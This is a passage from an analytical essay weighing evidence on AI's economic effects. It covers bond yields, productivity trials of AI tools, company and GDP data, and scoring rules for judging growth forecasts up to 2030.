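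Extinction risk raises interest rates, so low rates are evidence against imminent extinction as well as imminent explosive growth. But the risk of a disaster that would leave people alive but poor lowers rates, because a safe bond would be especially valuable to them. Fear of such a disaster could therefore keep rates low even if investors saw some chance of fast growth.

Government borrowing mostly makes high rates harder to interpret. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that raising the projected deficit by 1 percent of GDP adds about 0.25 percentage points to long-term real rates. They find that budget news accounts for only about a fifth of the roughly one-point rise in the neutral rate since 2020, and they call the rest a puzzle. Brookings (2025) lists both AI investment and government borrowing among the forces that could push the neutral rate up in the coming years. Companies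 are already borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. A further rise in rates would therefore not prove that investors expect faster growth. But these forces already contribute to the 2.75 percent, so AI-driven growth explains less of it.

A deeper objection is that growth may not make extra money less valuable. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, they may still have good reason to save even if they expect to be much richer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that interest rates might then not rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. New goods and Maresca's unequal gains are the best reasons to think that rates could be low while growth is fast.

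Without such an exception, the yields are inconsistent with confident forecasts of imminent explosive growth. A 50 percent chance that 30 percent growth will begin in ten years should add 2.3 points to the 30-year real rate. That would leave only 0.45 points of today's 2.75 percent for ordinary growth, impatience and government borrowing. A 10 percent chance fits today's rates easily, and an explosion in 2060 would come too late to affect a 30-year bond. Markets therefore provide evidence against explosive growth soon, but almost no evidence about whether it will happen eventually.

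### Bets on growth

Few people have bet on growth directly. Of the bets that exist, Moll and Imas's bet against 15 percent growth in the United States has the clearest terms. Metaculus users forecast when world output will first exceed its previous peak by 30 percent, but they don't stake money, and Andrews and Farboodi report that only 144 people had taken part by June 2026.

Bets also tend to understate how likely people think explosive growth is, for the same reason that bonds do. After three years of 30 percent growth, people would be more than twice as rich, so winning $100 would mean less than half as much to them. With ψ at 1, someone who thought this outcome had a 50 percent chance would want odds of about two to one to bet on it. To avoid the problem, the sceptic can pay the believer the stake now, and the believer can repay it with interest if growth stays ordinary.

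## Trials, company data and national statistics so far

Trials, company records and national statistics show what AI has done so far, whereas bond yields and bets reflect what people expect it to do. Technical workers say AI makes them about three times as fast, but its effect on American output is still too small to identify. Much of the gain on single tasks doesn't reach the whole economy, because workers use some of the saved time for less useful work and much of the extra work has to wait until somebody checks it.

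### Trials of AI at work

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. Acemoglu based his estimate of AI's cost savings on two early studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. The other, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The paper's latest version reports that agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average with the assistant. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

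Programmers show a similar pattern. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26 percent on average. Junior developers accounted for most of the increase, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

When beginners gain the most, the average gain per person overstates the increase in the team's output. Suppose half of a team are beginners who produce half as much as their colleagues. If AI raises the beginners' output by 34 percent and does nothing for the others, the average gain per person is 17 percent, but the team produces only 11 percent more.

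*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. A randomly chosen group got an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, 80 percent of this group used the tool, and those users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. An earlier version of the paper reports that the tool mainly changed work habits that people could change alone, and had less effect on those that required colleagues to change too.

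The average saving across everyone offered the tool is 1.6 hours, or 4 percent of a 40-hour week. By the earlier estimate, cognitive workers' pay makes up about 37 percent of American income. If all of them saved 4 percent of their time and spent it working just as productively, output would get a one-time increase of about 1.5 percent. Some of the workers in the trial evidently spent part of the saved time at home instead.

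Most of these studies tested tools that answer questions or complete a line of code, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out. Companies have since moved to agents, which carry out longer jobs by themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Those given the new system supervised an agent that handled some of their chats. The trial lasted 17 days, and the next day Alibaba gave the system to everyone. Trials that end this way lose their comparison group, so they cannot show whether the gains grow or fade over the following year.

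### METR's two trials with programmers

METR's first trial, in early 2025, gave the most surprising result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, the tasks took longer. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) gives the results of both:

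| Group | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first figure, 19 percent longer, covers all 16 developers, but the second, 18 percent shorter, covers only ten of them, and neither result in the second trial rules out zero effect. Taken at face value, the change means that AI's contribution to output per hour improved by 45 percent in about a year.

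METR believes AI now speeds developers up, and that its second trial understates by how much. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Agents also make it unclear how long a task took, because developers work on something else while an agent is running.

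The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR's reading is reasonable, but the size of the true gain is harder to determine. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6 percent across all submitted tasks and 12 percent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The bias is modest if the tasks developers held back resemble this second group, but large if they resemble the 20-hour task.

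Surveying people directly avoids this problem but creates others. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

AI can make people much faster without making their work much more valuable. Suppose a researcher spends half of each month on an analysis that AI cannot help with, and the other half using AI to make charts that would have taken two and a half months by hand. The same work would have taken three months without AI, so she is three times as fast. But if the charts matter little and she would never have made them by hand, her work is hardly more valuable than before.

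Even the lower survey answers may be too high. In the first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know this result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR (2026) also examined records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, a coding agent. It estimated that the agent reduced the time needed for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13, and it treats these estimates as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

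### From code written to software used

Company records cover months of ordinary work, but other things change in those months too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting). The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

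AI probably did not cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compare developers before and after they adopted AI, and allow for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they find a gain of 46 percent. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, give gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither of which is statistically significant. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Estimates from the same records therefore range from 14 percent to a doubling, depending on how much of the general rise one attributes to AI.

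The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues could not measure what the added code was worth. The gain was 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This difference matters for the wider economy because many businesses depend on old software. The company placed no limit on AI spending, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

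Code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. This gives some support to Coey's argument that firms will work on whatever holds them back. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but many defects never lead to a reversal.

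In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further towards the customer, from commits (saved sets of changes) to releases (finished versions that people can install). They used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

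| Activity | After adopting all the AI tools studied, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Excluding agents that work alone, commits rose by 140 percent and releases by 30 percent, so most of the gain in commits does not show up in releases. The usual summary gives a 180 percent rise in coding activity, but that figure includes those agents. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer and colleagues did not calculate the agents' effect on releases, because the agents cannot release software themselves.

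Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the human work that remains, such as review and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.2 to 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Suppose writing code makes up half the cost of software and AI makes it free. With an elasticity of 0.25, software output rises by 26 percent under the weak-links formula if the programmers don't use the time saved for other work. If they all move to the remaining work and are equally good at it, output rises by about 150 percent. Much of the missing gain may therefore come later, once companies have reorganised.

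More software is useful only if people want it. The number of new apps has risen since 2025 in four large app marketplaces, though hardly at all in one of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months, which Demirer and colleagues measure by downloads or ratings, has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. These marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, so this result does not show that the additional code was worthless.

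### Profits and adoption

If AI made whole companies more productive, some of the gain might appear in their profits. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues), and 37 percent said AI had added something to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. In the previous survey, 39 percent said so (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). With samples of this size, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Over the same period, the share whose organisations had moved beyond pilot projects rose from 38 to 44 percent. Of those who use AI at work, 80 percent said it made them more productive.

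Flat profits are weak evidence of flat productivity, because competition can force companies to pass the gain from AI on to customers through lower prices. Output per worker would then rise while profits stayed the same. The survey question is also imprecise, since a company whose profit from AI has grown tenfold gives the same answer as last year. This is a weaker reason for caution, because the share of respondents who attribute at least 5 percent of earnings to AI and call its effect significant has also stayed at about 6 percent.

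Estimates of how many companies use AI differ even more. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's survey say their organisations use it regularly, while the Census Bureau put the share of firms using it at 18 percent in late 2025. The Bureau counts every firm equally and most firms are small, whereas more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenues above $1 billion. The growth models depend on how much of their work people do with AI, which neither survey measures.

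### The latest national figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimated that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Four weeks later, its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.3 percent. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) attributes the change mainly to higher figures for investment and consumer spending.

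An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The economy grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months, and the revision adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth over the whole year. That is more than the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast of 0.15 points a year from AI, as given in Cunningham's list, and about three times Acemoglu's figure for TFP. GDP data therefore cannot confirm either forecast.

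Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the same quarter and by 2.1 percent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. These figures came out before the GDP revision, which will probably raise them. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

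The improvement is real, but its timing does not fit AI well, because it covers three years before ChatGPT existed. The Polish business daily Parkiet, in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, gives revised productivity growth of 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025. Growth therefore slowed in 2025, while companies were adopting coding agents. AI may have prevented a sharper slowdown, but the totals cannot show whether it did.

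Labour's share of business output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most models of strong AI predict such a fall, but the share was already trending down before modern AI. The figure is also based on a different definition from the 60 percent in the Anthropic scenarios, so it does not show that labour's share has already fallen further than in the substantial scenario, where it drops to 56.1 percent.

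Employment has changed little, and Korinek and colleagues call AI's effects on the labour market so far relatively muted. According to the Penn Wharton figures that Cunningham quotes, employment in jobs that AI could automate completely had fallen by 0.75 percent since 2021, and growth in other highly exposed occupations had slowed since 2022. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which discouraged hiring at technology companies, so AI is only one possible cause. Young people entering the job market might feel AI's effects first, but studies of starting wages in exposed occupations have given mixed results.

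### Growth from building and growth from using

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it, because a new data centre counts as investment. US business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Investment in information processing equipment rose by 37.4 percent and in software by 9.6 percent. These figures give little evidence about whether AI makes other companies more productive.

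It also overstates how much the building adds to American output, because the United States imports much of the equipment. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that pays for imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by $4 billion.

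The surge in chip imports did not reduce US GDP. Statisticians subtract imported chips only because the investment figure already includes them. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that net exports weighed on growth as chip imports surged, which is how the accounts present it. Any estimate of what data centres contribute has to count both the investment and the imports.

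As a rough example, suppose information processing equipment makes up 2 percent of GDP. If it grows 37.4 percent in a year, it appears to add 0.75 percentage points to annual GDP growth. If three fifths of the equipment is imported, the true addition is 0.3 points.

Even that may be too much, because builders and electricians who work on data centres would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Rainey thinks data centres have displaced home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates for the same fall, so the size of this effect is unclear.

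Construction adds to growth only while spending rises. If companies spend $700 billion this year and again next year, the second year's spending supports output but adds nothing to growth. RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) quotes Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, who expects American growth to rely increasingly on an investment boom driven by AI, defence and restocking. If he is right, strong GDP growth in 2027 will be poor evidence that AI has made the economy more productive.

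Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years. GDP counts the replacements as new output without subtracting the old chips. TFP is a better guide to gains from using AI because it removes growth that comes from having more equipment, though economists have to estimate how much equipment companies have and how heavily they use it.

### Why a small effect today fits very different futures

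Korinek and colleagues offer two explanations for the quiet labour market. AI's effects may stay small, or the economy may be at the very beginning of the extreme scenario. Current data cannot separate the two because all three of their scenarios start from the same small gain. Their settings imply that by mid-2026 AI has raised TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent, or GDP by at most about 1 percent once firms have added capital. That is less than 0.3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's launch.

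Data from the next year or two would not necessarily help much in choosing between forecasts. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026, its contribution could then stay at that level or double every year.

| Year | Constant contribution, points | Doubling contribution, points |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2027 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2030 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2033 | 0.1 | 12.8 |

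In 2027 the two futures differ by 0.1 points, half of what the latest GDP revision added to growth over a year. By 2033 the difference would be obvious. Almost any small number is consistent with the start of an explosion, so that consistency is weak evidence for one. The case for continued doubling has to rest on evidence that AI keeps getting better at work and that people use it for more of their work. METR's results for returning developers are a little evidence of the first, and He and colleagues' finding that gains grow with use is some evidence of the second.

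### What GDP misses

GDP mostly records what people pay for. If someone uses a free chatbot to translate a letter instead of paying a translator, GDP falls even though the person gets the translation and keeps the money. Korinek and colleagues leave the value of AI in the home out of their model because it lies largely outside GDP. GDP also doesn't count the benefit of working less in the evening, as people did in Dillon and colleagues' trial.

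Something similar happens when companies build software instead of buying it. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI. Statisticians count purchased software at its market price, but they usually value software a company writes for its own use at its production cost. If AI lowers that cost, the recorded value can fall even when the software is just as good.

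These omissions matter a great deal for the low forecasts but much less for the high ones. If 100 million Americans each saved an hour a week at home, and an hour was worth $20, the benefit would be about $100 billion a year, or a third of a percent of GDP, which is several years of the growth Acemoglu estimates. For a single year of 20 percent growth to go unmeasured, the same people would each have to save about 60 hours a week.

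## How to test a sharp forecast against a vague one

Today's small effects fit both low and high forecasts, so the forecasts have to be judged on future data. Meteorologists have long compared forecasters this way. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts, which is the one with the narrowest ranges among those whose stated probabilities match how often events happen.

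### Calibration before sharpness

A useful forecast has to be both sharp and calibrated. Sharpness alone is worthless, since anyone can announce that growth will be exactly 2.5 percent. To show why calibration alone is not enough, Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts by several forecasters. One looked at current conditions each time, while another ignored them and always gave the long-run distribution. Both were well calibrated, since about 90 percent of outcomes fell inside their 90 percent ranges, but the second forecaster's ranges were 41 percent wider. Similarly, an economist who answers every question about AI with the historical record of growth would be hard to fault on average but little help if conditions have changed.

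A range too wide ever to be wrong is neither well calibrated nor sharp. A 90 percent range should miss one time in ten, so a forecaster who never misses is making the ranges too wide. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a method sharp if its ranges are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast, such as a weather forecast based on past climate. For average American growth over a decade, the naive 90 percent range is roughly zero to 4 percent a year.

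Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) add in *Probabilistic Forecasting* that forecasts should be as sharp as the available information allows. A forecast made in 2029 should therefore be narrower than one made in 2024, so ranking the two together would be unfair.

Checking calibration requires many outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm. Forecasters of AI's economic effects have no comparable set of outcomes. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of AI's economic impact "low" for robustness, and warn that people well calibrated on short, well-defined questions may do badly on long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

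Asking for many smaller forecasts would help show whether an economist's ranges are too narrow or too wide. Suppose an economist gives 90 percent ranges for ten quantities, such as productivity, wages and AI use, each year for four years. If the economist is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, about 36 of the 40 outcomes should fall inside the ranges, give or take two. If only 28 did, that would show overconfidence. If all 40 did, that would suggest the ranges were too wide, because a calibrated forecaster has only a 1.5 percent chance of a perfect record. But one recession could push a dozen of these quantities out of range together, so the 40 outcomes would be weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

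### Scoring five forecasts

A scoring rule puts calibration and sharpness into one number. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to what actually happened, where density means probability per percentage point of growth. Higher scores are better. (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty.) For a bell-shaped forecast with mean m and standard deviation s:

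score = −ln(s) − 0.92 − (outcome − m)² / (2s²)

A larger s lowers the score through the first term, whatever the outcome, but it also shrinks the last term, which is the penalty for being wrong.

The table shows how five invented forecasts of American growth in the year to January 2030 would score if growth were 2.5 percent, or if it matched the rate in Anthropic's substantial or extreme scenario.

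| Forecast | Score if growth is 2.5% | If 5.4% | If 15.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mean 2.5, standard deviation 1.5 | −1.3 | −3.2 | −38 |
| Wide: mean 6, standard deviation 6 | −2.9 | −2.7 | −3.9 |
| High: mean 15, standard deviation 4 | −7.2 | −5.2 | −2.3 |
| Anything from 0 to 30, equally likely | −3.4 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| 95% narrow, 5% high | −1.4 | −3.2 | −5.3 |

If growth is an ordinary 2.5 percent, the wide forecast scores 1.6 points less than the narrow one, because its density there was 6 percent per percentage point instead of 27. But if growth reaches 15.4 percent, the wide forecast scores 34 points more. If those were the only possible outcomes, the wide forecast would be the better choice for anyone who gave the higher one more than about a 4 percent chance.

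The last row keeps the narrow forecast but gives the high one a 5 percent chance. This lowers the score by only 0.05 points in an ordinary year, much less than the wide forecast does, and still avoids the −38 if growth explodes. The wide forecast is a poor way to allow for an explosion because it spreads probability over outcomes its author may not believe in, including a 16 percent chance that the economy shrinks.

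An outcome can therefore count against a forecast of 0 to 30 percent, even if no growth rate in that range would refute it. The forecast would score −3.4 for any growth rate in the range and would beat the narrow forecast only if growth exceeded 5.6 percent, so it would usually lose.

The −38 is somewhat suspect because it comes mostly from the shape of the bell curve. Taken literally, the narrow forecast gives growth of 15.4 percent or more a chance of less than one in 10^17, and nobody can be that sure. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery note that the logarithmic score lacks robustness, because one extreme miss can dominate an average over many forecasts. They suggest the more robust continuous ranked probability score, a penalty in percentage points that equals the size of the miss when a forecast gives just one number. At 15.4 percent growth, it gives the narrow forecast a penalty of 12,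 the wide one 6.3 and the high one 1.0. The order is the same, but the gaps are much smaller. This score is better for comparing records over many ordinary years, although the logarithmic score is better for exposing someone who has carelessly ruled out explosive growth.

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect to score best by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the wide forecast expects an average score of −3.2 from publishing it. Keeping the same mean but reporting a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 6 would lower the expected score to −9.3, and reporting 12 would lower it to −3.5.

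### How much one observation is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one forecast over another. It is the probability of the observation under one forecast divided by its probability under the other. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two forecasts' logarithmic scores.

Suppose one economist expects growth of 5.4 percent in the year to January 2030 and another expects 2.4 percent, as in Anthropic's substantial and modest scenarios. Suppose also that chance typically moves growth in a single year by about 1.5 points in either direction. If growth turns out to be 5.4 percent, the likelihood ratio is e^(3²/(2 × 1.5²)) = e², or about 7 to 1 in favour of the first economist. If chance typically moved growth by 2 points, the ratio would be about 3 to 1.

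A ratio of 7 to 1 is useful but not decisive. Someone who gave the substantial scenario a 10 percent chance and the modest one 90 percent would now put them at about 45 and 55 percent. Even if the first economist is right about the underlying rate, there is also a 16 percent chance that bad luck pushes growth below 3.9 percent, in which case the reading favours the wrong forecast.

GDP data from before then would be even less informative. Growth of 3 percent in 2027, as in the substantial scenario, would favour that scenario over the modest one by only 1.25 to 1. Growth of 6 percent, as in the extreme scenario, would favour that scenario over the modest one by 35 to 1.

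The share of tasks that AI performs could separate the modest and substantial scenarios sooner. Under the scenarios' equations, that share would reach about 2.2 percent by January 2028 in the modest case and 3.9 percent in the substantial one. If a survey measured the share to within about a quarter of its value, a reading of 3.9 percent would favour the substantial scenario by about 12 to 1. If the survey were typically wrong by a factor of two, the ratio would fall to 1.4 to 1, hardly better than the ratio from GDP data. Today's estimates of AI use differ by more than a factor of two, so better surveys would do more to settle the dispute than another two years of GDP data.

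### Shenk's three tests

Shenk's commentary in AI Frontiers proposes ways to test which jobs AI can automate, whether institutions will let the economy absorb it, and whether AI can automate research. He is right to look for evidence about mechanisms instead of waiting for GDP data, but some of his tests would give similar results under rival forecasts.

To test forecasts about jobs, he would watch wages. If copywriters' wages fall while nurses, teachers and tradespeople remain valuable, he would conclude that Acemoglu is right that AI automates only easy tasks. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining and new licensing rules can explain, he would conclude that AI is learning the hard tasks too.

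Anthropic's extreme scenario includes both results. In Korinek and colleagues' figures for 2030, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent below their no-AI path, and wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent above it. An office worker who would have earned $80,000 without AI would therefore earn about $71,000, and an electrician who would have earned $50,000 would earn about $67,000. Shenk would count the lower office pay and higher trade pay as support for Acemoglu, but he would count the narrowing of the gap from $30,000 to $4,000 as support for the other side.

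Part of the test might still work for nurses and teachers, because Korinek and colleagues place health practitioners and teachers in the cognitive group, whose average wage falls, while Acemoglu's argument implies that their pay should not fall. But everyone in a group earns the same wage in the model, so it has no separate forecast for nurses. Shenk's health workers are also split between the two groups, since the model counts home health aides and medical assistants among the other occupations.

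Even a large wage effect may not show up in wages. Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly employers adjust pay:

| Cognitive wages | Wage against the no-AI path | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust at once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Close half the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Close a tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

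In the last case, wages alone don't show the harm AI does to office workers. Total pay, which combines wages and jobs, is a much better measure. It falls by roughly 27 to 43 percent in all three cases. With ordinary wage adjustment, total cognitive pay is 0.3 percent below where it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 4.6 percent below in the substantial one and 31 percent below in the extreme one. The forecasts agree that pay falls but differ greatly on how much, so the wage test has to specify amounts.

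Shenk's test of institutions is better. He would check whether AI use keeps accelerating in regulated, labour-intensive sectors such as health care, or levels off where licensing and liability rules apply. A plateau would count against forecasts that assume broad adoption, but it would not prove that the rules were responsible, because AI might be unreliable at medical work. Comparing similar tasks under different rules, such as reading X-rays of animals and of people, would help separate the two explanations. Rapid adoption in hospitals would fit both Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year and forecasts of explosive growth, so the test does little to distinguish among the higher forecasts.

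For research, Shenk lists several signs of a feedback loop: papers that credit AI with hypotheses or experimental designs, more patents per dollar of research spending, a shorter wait before the first patent filing, and more successful clinical trials. Credit in papers would be weak evidence, because scientists would also credit a tool that brought a one-time gain. Patent counts could rise because AI makes applications easier to write, much as programmers' commits rose far more than their releases. Clinical trial success is harder to inflate, but trials take years. His main criterion, that research output should grow with computing power instead of with the number of scientists, is the most useful, though he sets no threshold or date for it.

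In May 2026 Shenk judged the sceptics to be "winning on points", but accepted that the optimists' forecasts concern later years. Both sides' forecasts imply small effects so far, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evidence to date barely favours either side.

### What to watch from 2027 to 2030

In a working paper described by ProMarket, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron argue that forecasts differ partly because some models focus on what AI can do now. They would pay more attention to how fast AI is adopted and how much of a job it can eventually do. The first measure in the table, the share of tasks AI performs, combines the two.

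The published figures are Korinek and colleagues' values for 2030, with their extreme scenario in the explosive column. Growth in that scenario is 15.4 percent, below the usual 20 to 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, but it is still accelerating. The inferred entries come from models and estimates in earlier sections, and no forecaster has committed to them.

| Observable | Modest | Substantial | Explosive | When the forecasts part | Basis |
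|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% | Early 2028, with good surveys | Published; timing inferred |
| Productivity gain per task | 35%, not rising | 57%, rising slowly | 123%, rising fast | By 2028, with repeated trials | Published; timing inferred |
| Growth in ideas per human researcher | Keeps falling about 5% a year | Falls more slowly | Rises year after year | In software first, elsewhere probably after 2030 | Inferred |
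| Long-term real interest rate, against a no-AI economy | 0.2 points higher | About 2 points higher | About 7 points higher | Possibly before growth changes | Inferred |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | Early 2028 for explosive, 2029 or 2030 for the rest | Published; timing inferred |
| Robot output | Near its past trend | Near its past trend | Up at least 30% a year | Factory building may show it a year or two ahead | Inferred |
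| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | Early 2028 for explosive, 2030 for the rest | Published; timing inferred |

The gains per task already differ a little between the scenarios in mid-2026, but their change over time is easier to test than their level. If researchers repeated the same trial every year with the latest tools, the gain would stay flat in the modest scenario, while workers' output on those tasks would rise by about 3 percent a year in the substantial scenario and 10 percent in the extreme one. The tasks have to stay the same, or a change in what people use AI for could look like progress.

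Measured research productivity depends on what counts as an input. Output per unit of total effort can fall even during explosive growth, because AI workers add to the effort. Output per human researcher avoids that problem. Output per dollar can also mislead. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the research budget is a third larger than without AI, but ideas grow only about a fifth faster, so idea growth per research dollar is about 9 percent lower. A fall like that would fit this scenario, but not forecasts that rely on strong research feedback.

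The interest-rate entries assume that investors expect the growth in each column to last, and that real rates rise by 0.53 points for each extra point of expected growth. The 7 points are a large extrapolation from that estimate. Korinek and colleagues give a return to capital of 8.3 percent in the extreme scenario, up from 6.5, but this is what machines and buildings earn, not a market interest rate. They plan to link the return to economic growth in a later version, which they say could raise it substantially. Interest rates are worth watching because they could move years before output does.

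Labour's share of income is a more robust measure than the average wage. When Korinek and colleagues vary how easily firms can add capital, the average wage ranges from 9 percent below its no-AI path to 30 percent above it in the extreme scenario, and from 2 percent below to 6 percent above in the substantial one. Any wage in the second range would therefore fit both scenarios. Labour's share stays between 41 and 49 percent in the extreme scenario and between 55 and 57 percent in the substantial one, so the ranges don't overlap. Under the paper's equations, the share would be about 56 percent by January 2028 in the extreme scenario and nearly 59 percent in the substantial one. A fall from 60 to 56 percent in four years would be nearly as large as the whole American decline in the four decades after 1980.

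Labour's share of income depends on how firms use AI as well as on how capable it is. Korinek and colleagues also combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's automation and scarce capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent above its no-AI path, but labour's share is only about 52 percent. A sharp fall in labour's share would therefore be good evidence that AI was replacing workers, but weaker evidence that a growth explosion was under way.

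Disappointing robot output in 2029 would be evidence against forecasts that growth of 20 or 30 percent will last through the 2030s, because physical production would have to expand at a similar rate. It would not contradict the extreme scenario, which reaches its growth rate without any advance in robots. The 30 percent in the table is the minimum growth in robot output needed for the longer-lasting growth. Robot output would probably have to grow much faster at first, because robots do only a small part of physical work today.

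Multiplying the likelihood ratios from all seven rows is valid only if their errors are independent. But a boom in data-centre construction could raise GDP, interest rates and capital's share together without making any other business more productive. The share of tasks and the gain per task are the best pair to start with, because their estimates come from different kinds of study.

### Turning a vague claim into a forecast

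Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, which need precise terms. For example, one of their triggers for reconsidering a plan is that AI systems "substantially" automate more than half of AI research. Two observers could disagree for years about whether that had happened unless they agreed beforehand on who counts the research and what "substantially" means.

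Take the claim that AI will transform the economy over the coming decade. It names no quantity, threshold or probability, and its date leaves ten years for excuses. An economist who finds the substantial scenario plausible could replace it with this:

- There is a 30 percent chance that AI will perform at least 10 percent of tasks in the American economy in January 2030, according to a named survey.
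- If it does, there is an 85 percent chance that GDP grew by more than 3.5 percent during 2029, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' estimate at the end of March 2030.
- If it does not, the chance of such growth is 25 percent.

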